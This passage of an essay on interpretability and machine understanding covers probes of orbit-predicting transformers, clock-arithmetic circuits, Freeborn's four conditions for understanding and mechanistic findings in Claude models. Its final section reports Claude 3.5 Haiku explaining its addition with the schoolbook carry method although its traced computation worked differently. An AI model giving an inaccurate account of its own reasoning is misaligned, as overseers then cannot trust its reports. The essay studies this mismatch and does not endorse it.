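Interventions give the most direct evidence. Suppose a patient takes his usual tablets and someone adds 5 milligrams to his chart entry. The two formulas' predictions now differ by 10 points, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 1, so this one patient is better evidence than the 1,600 ordinary patients were. But the intervention has to change only what it is meant to change. If a second nurse reads the altered chart and withholds the next tablet, x₁ changes too. Some interventions would also be unethical, such as sending patients with asthma home to see how many die.

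Data from new settings can sometimes replace an experiment. In a hospital where the chart records the prescribed dose and many patients skip tablets, the difference between x₂ and x₁ might have a standard deviation of 2. The error of 2x₁ would still be 1.0, but the error of 2x₂ would rise to √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. A hospital with nurses as careful as those in the first would give errors of 1.000 and 1.005 again, and even ten such hospitals would add very little evidence. Researchers should therefore look for settings where the two candidates' predictions are likely to differ. Even then a success may be a coincidence, as with the Titius-Bode rule's successful predictions for Uranus and Ceres.

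Sullivan suggests that researchers could strengthen the link for Deep Patient with clinical trials, long-term patient studies, or further statistical models that confirm the results. Trials test the effect of an intervention, and long-term studies can at least show which change came first. Further models fitted to the same records may all rely on the same proxy, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

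The third source of evidence is independent theory, meaning knowledge that did not come from the data used to fit the model. We know from pharmacology that a drug has to enter the body to have an effect, so the formula with the chart entry is not a serious candidate. Theory plays the same role in the melanoma case, and it is often all that researchers have when they can't experiment. It therefore also helps if scientists can connect an equation to principles they already accept, as Rowan and Doostan require.

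The theory has to be independent, though. When a Rashomon set is large, a researcher can usually find a model in it that agrees with what she already believes. Someone convinced that chart entries affect blood pressure could choose y = 2x₂, show that it is short and accurate, and offer it as confirmation. But formulas with the opposite implication fit just as well, so its fit would be no evidence for her theory.

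## Can a network predict well without the structure that produced the data?

Nobody knows the whole process that generates a set of medical records, so it is hard to tell how much of that process a model has captured. Simulated orbits avoid this difficulty because researchers compute them from Newton's laws. They can then train a network on the positions alone and look for Newton's force inside it. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and they disagree about what they found.

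### Five laws of gravity from one network

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had a star and up to ten planets, and the planets did not exert gravity on one another. The network received the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months and had to predict the next position.

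The network's predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no planet will move.

To test whether the network had learned more than a way of continuing orbits, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe. Anyone who learns from a few examples has to guess about the remaining cases, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to guess in some ways and not others. In Newtonian mechanics, everything about an orbit depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. If the network has organised orbits by their states, then after a little training on a new quantity that depends on the state, it should give similar answers for similar states.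 The probe has four steps:

1. The researchers make 100 small datasets. In each one, a different linear formula assigns a number to the state at 100 points taken from various orbits.
2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means that they continue its training on the new task.
3. They give all 100 copies the same new points and measure, for each pair of points, how close the copies' answers are.
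4. They compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

The network did badly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers then tried the force itself. They fine-tuned the network on the planets of our own solar system, with the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, took five samples of its predictions, and ran symbolic regression on each. Two of the five formulas were

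F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂)

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star. The other three were just as strange. With the oracle's predictions, the same procedure returned Newton's law of gravitation all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. The second formula omits distance, and its value stays between 0.54 and 1 for any mass, although the planets' masses alone varied by a factor of 10,000. More likely, the network's function has no short summary and the search returned five poor approximations. The network still failed to recover Newton's law, since the oracle's predictions did have a short summary.

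The network could infer almost nothing about a planet's own mass from the positions, while the oracle received the mass directly, so comparing them may look unfair. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass that circle a common centre, where the ratio of the masses can be calculated from the sizes of the two orbits, and got almost the same results. In the solar-system test, they rescaled the forces within each orbit so that the mass didn't matter, but the network still got the direction of the force wrong, even though it was always straight towards the sun.

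The board game Othello shows more clearly what a network may learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and the next move the networks ranked as most likely was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions had pieces of the wrong colour on some squares, but they often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The network had been trained to predict moves, and it had retained enough information about the board to do that.

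The Othello results also show that the probe's scores can miss something useful a network has learned about the board. One of its two scores measures how well a network separates different boards, and the transformer scored lower after training on games (0.62) than an untrained copy did (0.84). The other score hardly changed. Yet when both copies had to learn which player had more pieces, the one trained on games reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the untrained one 75.4.

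### Did the test erase the force?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning destroyed what Vafa and colleagues were looking for. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so a bad result afterwards might be caused by the test. Internò and colleagues instead used a linear probe, which leaves the weights unchanged and fits a linear regression from the network's internal activity to the quantity of interest. They repeated the orbit experiment and tested each method on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

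| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass. Internò and colleagues found that the parts of the network that changed most during fine-tuning carried less information afterward about the planet's speed and distance, but as much about mass as before.

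This is good evidence that the original network contained information about the force, but weaker evidence that it contained Newton's law. An average error of 25 per cent is large for a law of physics, and the researchers chose which layer to probe based on results from the same 50 test sets, which may make the probe look more accurate than it is. The formula they extracted from the probe was 1/r² plus an extra term that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r².

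Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues trained networks on a simulated supernova, which the networks predicted badly, and a linear probe for the gas's internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.71, because the network learned the answer from the new labels. So a fine-tuned network's score depends on the new data as well as on what the network had learned before. Vafa and colleagues can reply that they care about this combination, since a scientist who wants to use a network for a new problem will usually have to fine-tune it. Information about the force is not much help to her if a little further training wipes it out.

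### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as words in a vocabulary. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are no more related to the network than distant ones, so it has to learn which bins lie close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network's internal codes for the bins and found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. They think a network without an accurate map can't compute distances, and so can't compute gravity.

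That inference doesn't follow, because each bin's code identifies its position exactly, and later layers can decode it even if a linear regression on the codes doesn't recover it exactly. The network predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999, which it could not have done without accurate information about position. But the bins make learning harder. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error grew with the number of bins and shrank with the amount of data. By their fitted formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

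They therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but this let small errors build up over a long forecast until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the best settings for each, networks that used numbers made better forecasts than networks that used bins.

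The force appeared clearly only after they made a third change, to the number of past positions the network could use. Their data contained one planet at a time, and the star's mass was always the same. They probed every layer and reported the best result.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Error of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
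| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network given two positions is Newtonian, because it computes a force and uses it to work out the next step. The network given 100 positions is Keplerian, because it fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve.

Limiting the network to two positions built in the fact that earlier positions don't matter. Newton's law of gravitation is second-order, meaning that it determines a planet's acceleration. The planet's position and velocity at one moment therefore fix the rest of its path, and two successive positions are enough to estimate both. The limit is a much weaker assumption than the ones Lemos and colleagues built into their model, and it doesn't specify that gravity follows an inverse-square law. But someone studying an unknown phenomenon would not know that two was the right number. If she chose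 the number that gave the most accurate forecasts, she would choose 100, and the network would learn the ellipse.

Longer contexts improve forecasts largely because they average out errors. With a time step of 0.2, an error of 0.01 in one of two positions changes the estimated velocity by 0.05, and ten steps later the forecast is off by about 0.1 even without further errors. A small error in one of 100 positions hardly changes the ellipse fitted to them. Shmueli's false formula had the same advantage, although here both descriptions are true.

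The two descriptions are also closely related. When the star's mass is known, the size of the ellipse fixes the planet's energy, and both follow from the planet's position and velocity. So two positions are enough to determine the ellipse, and the force depends only on the planet's current position. Each network therefore has all the information needed for both descriptions, and the probes measure how directly a linear regression can read each one.

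### A force that comes free with the forecast

Anyone who predicts the next position accurately from the last two has already done most of the work of calculating the force. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

In the units that Liu and colleagues use, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has an acceleration of 1 towards its star. With their time step of 0.2, three successive values of its horizontal coordinate are 0.98007, 1 and 0.98007. The second difference is 0.98007 − 2 + 0.98007, or −0.0399, and dividing it by 0.2² gives −0.997, close to the true acceleration of −1. A huge lookup table of past orbits would pass this test if it returned the right next position, though nobody would say it contained a law of gravity.

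Internò and colleagues derive a more general version of this point. For a network that predicts by adding a change to the current state, they bound the error of the best linear probe in terms of the network's prediction error, the length of the time step, and how sharply the quantity curves as the state changes. They present this as a reason to trust linear probes. But it also means that when the time step is short and the curvature is small, accurate prediction by itself guarantees that a linear probe can read the quantity, so finding it tells us little that we didn't already know from the forecasts.

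The argument fails close to the star, where the force changes quickly. The most elongated small orbits in Liu and colleagues' data come within 0.1 of the star. The true acceleration there is 100, but the planet moves so far in one time step that the second difference gives only 19. A few such strong forces have a large effect on R², so a probe that recovered only the second difference probably couldn't reach 0.999.

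However, a linear regression could also recover the force from the planet's current position, which the network receives as an input. The star's mass never changes in these data, so the force depends only on that position. Each layer computes many nonlinear functions of the position, and the regression may be able to combine them into an inverse square that the network itself never uses. Probing an untrained network of the same size would show how much of the 0.999 comes from this.

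Neither explanation accounts for the difference between the two networks. The network with 100 positions also receives the current position and forecasts more accurately, so the force should be at least as easy to derive from its inputs and outputs. Yet the best probe of its internal activity reaches only about 0.9. Context length changed how the network arranges its information, which is the best-supported part of Liu and colleagues' conclusion.

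### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use to compute its outputs. Liao and Cao (2026) tested for this in *The Objective Decides* by changing the information. One of their networks predicts the next state of a pendulum, and a linear probe reads the pendulum's energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00. They replaced the part of the activity that encodes energy in one swing with the value from a different swing, then let the network finish its prediction. The prediction hardly changed, and altering a random part of the activity had at least as much effect.

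They obtained the same result for a planet's orbit, where the probe for energy had an R² of 0.80. The energy of an orbit fixes the size of its ellipse, so a probe can recover that size from a network whose forecasts don't depend on it. This is relevant to the network that Liu and colleagues call Keplerian, but the result may not carry over, because an ellipse is more useful to a network that receives 100 noisy positions than to one that receives the pendulum's exact state.

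Liao and Cao then trained a new output layer on the same unchanged network to report how far the pendulum would swing. With this layer, replacing the energy changed the answer almost exactly as it should. They infer that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. But they trained only the new layer, so their experiment shows something slightly different, which is that another system can use information that the original network carries but does not seem to need.

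A null result from this test is not conclusive either, because a network may store the same quantity in several places and Liao and Cao replaced only one of them. They accept that their method can therefore underestimate how much a network uses a quantity. In another experiment, however, the method detected a difference that probes missed. Twelve networks performed a task that they could also solve by a shortcut, and the probe gave an R² of 1.00 for all twelve. When the shortcut stopped working, six still answered correctly and the other six had an accuracy of 14 per cent. A score based on replacing the quantity separated the two groups.

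Liu and colleagues report no test of this kind on their orbit networks. In such a test, an experimenter could change the readable force on the planet at radius 1 from 1 to 2. If the network uses the force as Newton's law requires, the planet's predicted position should move towards the star by an extra 0.2² × 1, or 0.04.

Even a successful intervention would need careful interpretation. Liao and Cao found that changing a quantity that is nearly a linear function of the output changes the output automatically. When the time step is short, the force is almost such a quantity, because the next position is a sum of a few terms, including the force. An experimenter who changes the force in the last layers might therefore only be editing the forecast, so an early layer would make a better test. IAIFI, an American institute for artificial intelligence and physics, describes a study of transformers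 trained on oscillators that looked for causal evidence as well as correlations. The study found that the transformers compute the matrix exponential, a standard way to calculate a later state from the present one.

### Unfamiliar orbits

Liu and colleagues suggest that a Newtonian network would also predict correctly in situations unlike any in its training, where a Keplerian one would fail. They call this speculation and report no test of it. For some situations, we can work out whether it is true without a test.

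Suppose the star is twice as heavy as in training. Two positions show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but working out how strongly the star pulls on it takes at least a third. The network given two positions, which supposedly computes the force, therefore cannot detect the heavier star and will wrongly predict the old acceleration. A network given 100 positions could in principle detect the change if its training included stars of different masses.

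Now suppose the star is the usual one and a comet knocks the planet onto a new orbit. Two time steps after the collision, both positions in the short context belong to the new orbit, and the network can forecast normally. The long context still contains dozens of positions from the old orbit, and a single ellipse can't fit both orbits, so the short context has the advantage here. Whether a network extrapolates well therefore depends on what changes, not only on whether the network is Newtonian.

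Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran related tests in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, though not on the network with two positions. They trained transformers of several designs on orbits and fine-tuned each on 25 true forces per orbit. They then tested the predicted force directions on changed orbits without further training. The score is the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, so a perfect match scores 1 and perpendicular directions score 0.

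| Test | Plain transformer | Best of nine designs |
|---|---|---|
| Same orbits as in fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| More elongated orbits | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Star twice as heavy | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The best design used positions relative to the star and an extra training objective that linked each body's movement to changes in the network's internal activity. It kept its lead on the changed orbits, but its scores were low everywhere. The star's mass does not affect the direction of the force at a given position, yet the score fell from 0.54 to 0.41, so the network must have relied on something other than the direction to the star. The figures for this design come from a single training run, so the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

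Christou and colleagues also found that a network can predict a planet's path more accurately while following the laws of motion less closely. Angular momentum stays constant on a real orbit, which is why Kepler's equal-areas law holds. Among the six designs compared in their main forecasting test, the most accurate had an average squared error of 0.06, compared with 0.20 for a simpler version, but the angular momentum of its predicted orbits drifted more (0.61 compared with 0.45).

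Researchers have made networks extrapolate more reliably by building in part of the law that generates the data. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) tested models by reversing the sign of the gravitational constant, so that bodies repel one another. A plain transformer failed to predict the change, but a model with a built-in rule that force is proportional to the constant predicted it without any examples of repulsion in its training. The same rule made the model wrongly predict repulsion when the true force depended on the square of the constant, so that reversing the sign should have had no effect. The model had fitted the ordinary data as well as before, and nothing in those data showed that the rule was wrong.

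*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) reports a similar pattern for electric charges. Only the model that was given how the force depends on a parameter could extrapolate to new values of that parameter. The researchers had left out the role of particle width, and for that parameter the error rose to 111 times its usual size.

### Two ways to add on a clock

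It is hard to show which steps a network takes when it predicts orbits. Researchers have had more success with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. Its training data included about a third of the possible sums, and it eventually got the others right too.

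The network had learned to use trigonometry. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines two numbers a and b with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w sets the size of the angle for each hour. A matching identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

A 12-hour clock, on which 9 + 5 is 2, shows why the network uses several values of w. When w is 30 degrees per hour, the right answer, 2, scores 1, barely above the 0.87 for the wrong answer 3. When w is 150 degrees per hour, 2 still scores 1 but 3 scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both values of w gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

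After finding these waves in the network's activity, Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used them. Its performance collapsed when they removed the few frequencies it appeared to use, but not when they removed the others. The probes of orbit networks don't provide this kind of evidence.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later showed that modest changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task. The network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle, instead of multiplying sines and cosines to add the angles. It then works out the answer from the midpoint's direction from the centre, which depends on the sum. This works poorly when the two numbers lie opposite or nearly opposite each other, like 9 and 3 on a clock, because the midpoint is then at or near the centre and has no clear direction.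 The network has to rely on other frequencies for those pairs.

The rule that produced the data is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. Neither network follows those steps, yet each can get all 12,769 sums right, so their answers alone can't distinguish the two methods. The researchers told them apart by examining the networks' internal activity and by noticing that the midpoint method is less confident about numbers far apart on the circle.

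## Does the model itself understand the structure it exposes?

The researchers who analyzed the addition networks worked out how each one adds. The networks themselves return only a number and have no output that could describe their method. People who say that a readable model understands itself may be crediting the model with its readers' understanding.

### Publishing the source code

Whether a model exposes its structure depends partly on what its readers can see, so exposure can change while everything inside the model stays the same. Suppose a company keeps the code of its tide-prediction program secret and then publishes it. Thousands of people can now follow the program's steps, but the program still runs with the same inputs, internal values and outputs. Publication therefore doesn't change how much, if anything, the program understands about tides.

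A model can expose its structure without understanding it. A printed equation is the extreme case. A classroom poster of Kepler's third law displays the law's whole structure, but somebody has to read the poster to draw a conclusion from it.

It doesn't seem necessary either. A judge who can't explain her decisions may still notice which of two plausible witnesses is unreliable. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) calls this tacit understanding. One of his examples is a physicist who catches a ball. She doesn't solve Newton's equations while it is in the air, but her brain has captured enough about how balls move for her to adjust to a slightly faster throw or a different angle. Her understanding has limits, as everyone's does, and she would probably miss the ball on the moon.

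A follower of Alison Hills could deny that the judge understands why the witness is unreliable, because Hills's account requires the judge to be able to put the reason into words. But this stricter requirement is also about what the judge can do. If surgeons mapped every connection in her brain and printed the map, they would expose the structure completely, but she still couldn't give the reason.

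### The room and the table

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shape, copies out the characters that the rules prescribe and passes them back. The people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the answers, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer only follows rules for handling symbols, and that this is not enough to understand what the symbols mean.

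The rules are in English, so the man can read every one he follows. He understands this readable model's computation step by step, but he has no idea what the questions are about.

A common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know which character means "rice". Defenders of the reply can say that when he reports in English that he doesn't know, this doesn't settle what running the memorised rules achieves. The answer depends largely on what the rules do, which Searle left open.

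In 1981, Ned Block described a machine whose rules clearly do too little to count as understanding. It stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. If there were 1,000 sensible things to type at each of 20 turns, it would need 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so nobody will build it. Within its length limit it would converse as well as a person, but the people who wrote the entries would have done all the thinking.

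The systems reply doesn't show that Block's machine understands, because the whole system is only a table and a way of searching it. Every entry in the table is legible, so a system can perform perfectly and be completely readable without understanding. Queloz and Beckmann explain this by separating competence, or what someone succeeds in doing, from understanding, which is a matter of how her mind is organised. They note that Robert Brandom rejects the separation and equates understanding with practical mastery. On his view, it is hard to see why Block's table would not understand the conversations it covers.

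### Freeborn's four conditions

If inner organisation matters, we need to know what kind counts. Freeborn proposes a deliberately thin account that could apply to people, machines and groups. A system understands some property of a target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. **Internal model:** part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. **Tracking:** this model follows the property systematically, without memorising it.
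3. **Bridge principles:** stable links connect the elements of the model to elements of the target.
4. **Derivation:** the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

One of his examples is a student studying the decay of barium-137m, a radioactive nucleus with a half-life of about 2.55 minutes. Her model is an equation in which the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei left. It tracks that number for a new sample of any size, which a list of old counts would not. Her bridge principles equate time in the model with time on the laboratory clock and take the decay constant from reference tables. She can then calculate that a sample of a million nuclei will shrink to about 250,000 in 5.1 minutes. A textbook containing the same equation can't do this, because it has no clock and makes no calculations.

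Freeborn suggests testing whether a system has only memorised by changing things that shouldn't matter, such as the lighting in a photograph of a cat, and checking whether the answer stays the same. A second test is whether the description of the system's strategy grows in proportion to the number of examples. Block's table fails the second test because every extra conversation needs its own entry.

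The derivation condition excludes much of the evidence from orbit networks. A researcher who trains a linear probe on a finished network may recover the force on a planet, but the network never runs the probe. Freeborn says such a reading can be evidence of information in the network without being part of the network's own competence. Otherwise we would have to credit objects with understanding whatever an observer can learn from them. We would have to say, for example, that an oak understands the climate because a forester can read past droughts in its rings.

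Experiments that change a network's internal activity also need an outsider, but they can show what the network does on its own. If an experimenter changes a game-playing network's record of one square of the board, and the network's next move changes to suit the altered board, then the network was already using that record to derive its moves.

Engineers could also build the probe into the system so that it runs on every orbit. The enlarged system would then derive the force, though the network inside it would not have changed. For this reason Freeborn treats the whole pipeline, from the measurements to the final output, as the candidate for understanding. He requires its makers to settle the links before use, rather than choose them afterwards to make the system look good.

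Freeborn's first experiment shows how hard it is to separate the system from the investigator's tools. He trained a 4,481-parameter network on 262,144 points in space, each labelled with a number that is zero on the surface of a doughnut. The surface where the network's output is zero also has exactly one hole, although the training data included no explicit information about holes. But a separate program extracts the surface, and a further calculation counts the hole. Freeborn describes the extraction as a tool of the human investigator in one place and as part of the system in another. By his own rule, the system derives the number of holes only if the extraction is part of it.

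The four conditions give different results for a formula, a program that finds formulas and a network.

| Condition | Printed orbital equation | Equation-discovery program | Orbit network, asked for the next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | Could serve as one for a reader | Yes, once it has found an accurate equation | Yes, in its internal activity |
| Tracking | Yes, it covers new cases | Yes, if the equation covers new cases | Yes, it predicts new systems accurately |
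| Bridge principles | The reader supplies them | Usually the user supplies them by labelling the columns | Fixed steps convert positions to inputs and outputs to positions |
| Derivation | None | Only if the program also computes predictions | Yes for the position, but not for the force |

The opaque network does best and the printed equation worst, the reverse of their order by readability. The conditions may seem too easy to meet. A telescope connected to a computer that runs Kepler's laws seems to meet all four for the position of Mars. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree throughout, so he can answer that this system understands one property to a small degree. People who find even this absurd will want a further condition.

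### Fractured understanding

Freeborn thinks that neural networks often meet his conditions, but untidily. According to his fractured understanding hypothesis, they typically learn a patchwork of partial regularities, each reliable in its own region, that don't combine into a few principles usable everywhere. Their internal variables also tend not to match the natural variables of the subject. He gives three reasons. A flexible network can fit the same data with many different patchworks. Training proceeds by small improvements and often reaches a patchwork first. Once the error is low, little in training pushes the network to reorganise.

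Freeborn illustrates this by imagining an inventor who shows a mechanical neural network to Emperor Rudolf II, Kepler's patron in Prague. He trained two modern versions on Tycho Brahe's records of Mars, including 12 oppositions (when the Earth passes between Mars and the sun).

The baseline version takes a date and returns the planet's longitude and latitude in the sky. It learns two curves made of straight pieces, one for each angle, and nothing in them corresponds to an ellipse. The curves pass close to the recorded positions, and Freeborn says they capture real regularities, including the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards. That is surprising for curves fitted to so few dates, since a loop lasts about ten weeks and oppositions come about 780 days apart. After the last recorded date, the final straight piece of each curve continues, so the model would predict that Mars drifts across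 the sky at a constant rate.

The Keplerian version learns a few numbers that describe an orbit, and fixed geometry converts the orbit into angles in the sky. It learned an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, compared with modern values of about 0.093 and 687 days. The learned numbers describe the orbit's shape because Freeborn built in the ellipse, the sun's place at one focus and the law of equal areas. He admits that it is debatable how much of the result should be credited to the network. The example supports the more modest conclusion that the choice of variables can determine whether a network's knowledge is divided into separate parts.

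*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between two networks that draw skulls that look identical. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose which would be the parents of the next set. The researchers then gave a second network the same layout with random weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the picture.

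Kumar and colleagues could display what each neuron does as an image. In the evolved Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, while in the trained copy nothing is symmetric until the output. A network can draw two matching eyes by computing each pixel's distance from the centre line, so that changing one weight widens both eyes. If it instead calculates the left and right eyes separately, the same kind of change makes them stop matching. When the researchers varied single weights, the evolved skull opened its mouth or winked, while the copy broke up into meaningless distortions.

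Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one idea in several disconnected places, and "entangled" means things that should be independent affect one another. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because people steered the evolution of one network through many different images while the other had a single target from the start. They say other uses of the standard training method might avoid the problem.

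Their result also differs from Freeborn's hypothesis that fractures show up as errors when the inputs change. The copied skull has no such errors, since the picture already covers every input the network can receive. The difference in representation appears only when somebody alters the network or tries to teach it something new. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, where two representations agree on everything observed but disagree under intervention. The interventions in the skull experiment change the model's computation, not anything in the world. They are evidence about how well the network could adapt, but they don't show whether it has any fact about skulls wrong.

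For language models, the evidence in the paper is thinner. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different methods for different objects, but a single method that sometimes misreads its inputs could produce the same mistakes. Kumar and colleagues add that such mistakes can disappear in larger models while the fracture remains, which would make the fracture very hard to detect from answers alone.

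### What researchers find inside language models

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) examines the internals of models and sorts the findings into three levels of understanding, each associated with a kind of internal mechanism.

At the lowest level, conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a direction in the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. The direction reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. So the direction affects the output, though a setting that extreme is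 weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary strength.

The next level, state-of-the-world understanding, consists of linking concepts into facts and updating them. The main example is Othello-GPT, another small network trained only on lists of Othello moves. Researchers withheld every game with a certain opening from training, a quarter of all possible games, and the network still predicted legal moves in those games. They first looked inside it for black and white pieces and found no simple encoding, but a linear probe worked when they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead. When they changed the colour of a piece in the network's internal record of the board, it predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. By Freeborn's standard this is good evidence of derivation, though the network seemed to rely less on that record near the end of a game, where simpler rules of thumb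 may be enough.

A model reaches the highest level, principled understanding, when one compact mechanism replaces many memorised cases, as in the network that adds using angles. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets the main conditions philosophers place on explanatory understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz qualify this picture because a language model rarely has only one mechanism for a task. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that favours sports in general and another that links Jordan's name to basketball. Good and bad mechanisms run in parallel, and a bad one can determine the answer. Researchers have found a circuit in a language model that handles the form of a logical argument correctly, but the model is still less likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion is absurd, such as that some apples are institutions. Beckmann and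 Queloz call this a "motley mix" and think it should limit our trust in models. A person who has grasped a principle can usually override her first guess, but a model may contain the principle and still answer using a cruder mechanism.

They also distinguish understanding fixed during training from the ability to find a new principle on the spot. In their account, language models were weaker at the second. In the ARC puzzles, which test this ability, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Newer models do much better on the original puzzles, but a high score doesn't show whether a model finds one rule per puzzle or combines many partial cues.

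### Causes, grasp and consciousness

Critics who find Freeborn's conditions too weak can require knowledge of causes. He mentions causal understanding as a stricter variety but doesn't develop it. Suppose a network forecasts storms from a barometer's reading. It has an internal model and fixed links to the instrument, and it derives the forecast itself. Whether it tracks storms in his sense depends on which changes we decide should make no difference. If we include somebody pushing the needle by hand, the network fails, because its forecast changes and the weather doesn't. It may pass if we include only changes of season or location. Freeborn accepts that this choice depends on our interests. A critic can therefore get much of the causal requirement by choosing a demanding set of changes, but the four conditions don't require that choice.

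The objection from grasp, in Hills and Grimm's sense, is that a system must be able to draw new conclusions from what it has. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the addition network does this, since it correctly computes sums it never saw in training. But these conclusions are all of one kind. A child who understands addition on a clock can also say what we must add to 9 to reach 2. The network cannot take that question as input, even though its angles contain everything needed to answer it. If grasp comes in degrees, the network has a little. A language model can at least take both questions as input, which makes it a better candidate than any single-purpose network.

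A third objection is that understanding requires consciousness. On this view, the room doesn't experience meaning, and more elaborate rules wouldn't change that. Freeborn sets aside conscious awareness, along with psychological accounts of understanding in general, because he wants a notion that could apply to machines. This narrows his subject but doesn't refute the objection. His opponents still have to explain what experience contributes to understanding. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide, since people who are sure they know how a bicycle works often turn out not to, and the physicist catches the ball without attending to how she does it. But consciousness could matter in some other way. If understanding does require it, evidence about a network's form or mechanisms can't establish that the network understands without a separate argument that it is conscious.

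### Whether a model can report on itself

All the examples so far concern a model's understanding of something outside it, such as a board or an orbit. To understand the structure it exposes, a model would need to apply the same abilities to its own computation. Language models are the natural ones to examine because they can answer questions about how they reached a result.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified internal features active for this one question and followed their effects on one another through to the answer. As Beckmann and Queloz summarise it, several routes run in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. Others compute how it ends, for example that the last digit is 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

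When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. This correctly explains how to add 36 and 59, but it isn't what the researchers found Claude doing. That's probably because Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately, by whatever means reduced its errors. The physicist would be making a similar mistake if she said she had caught the ball by solving Newton's equations. The mismatch shows that a fluent and correct explanation of addition can be false as a report of the model's computation, but it doesn't show that Claude fails to understand addition.

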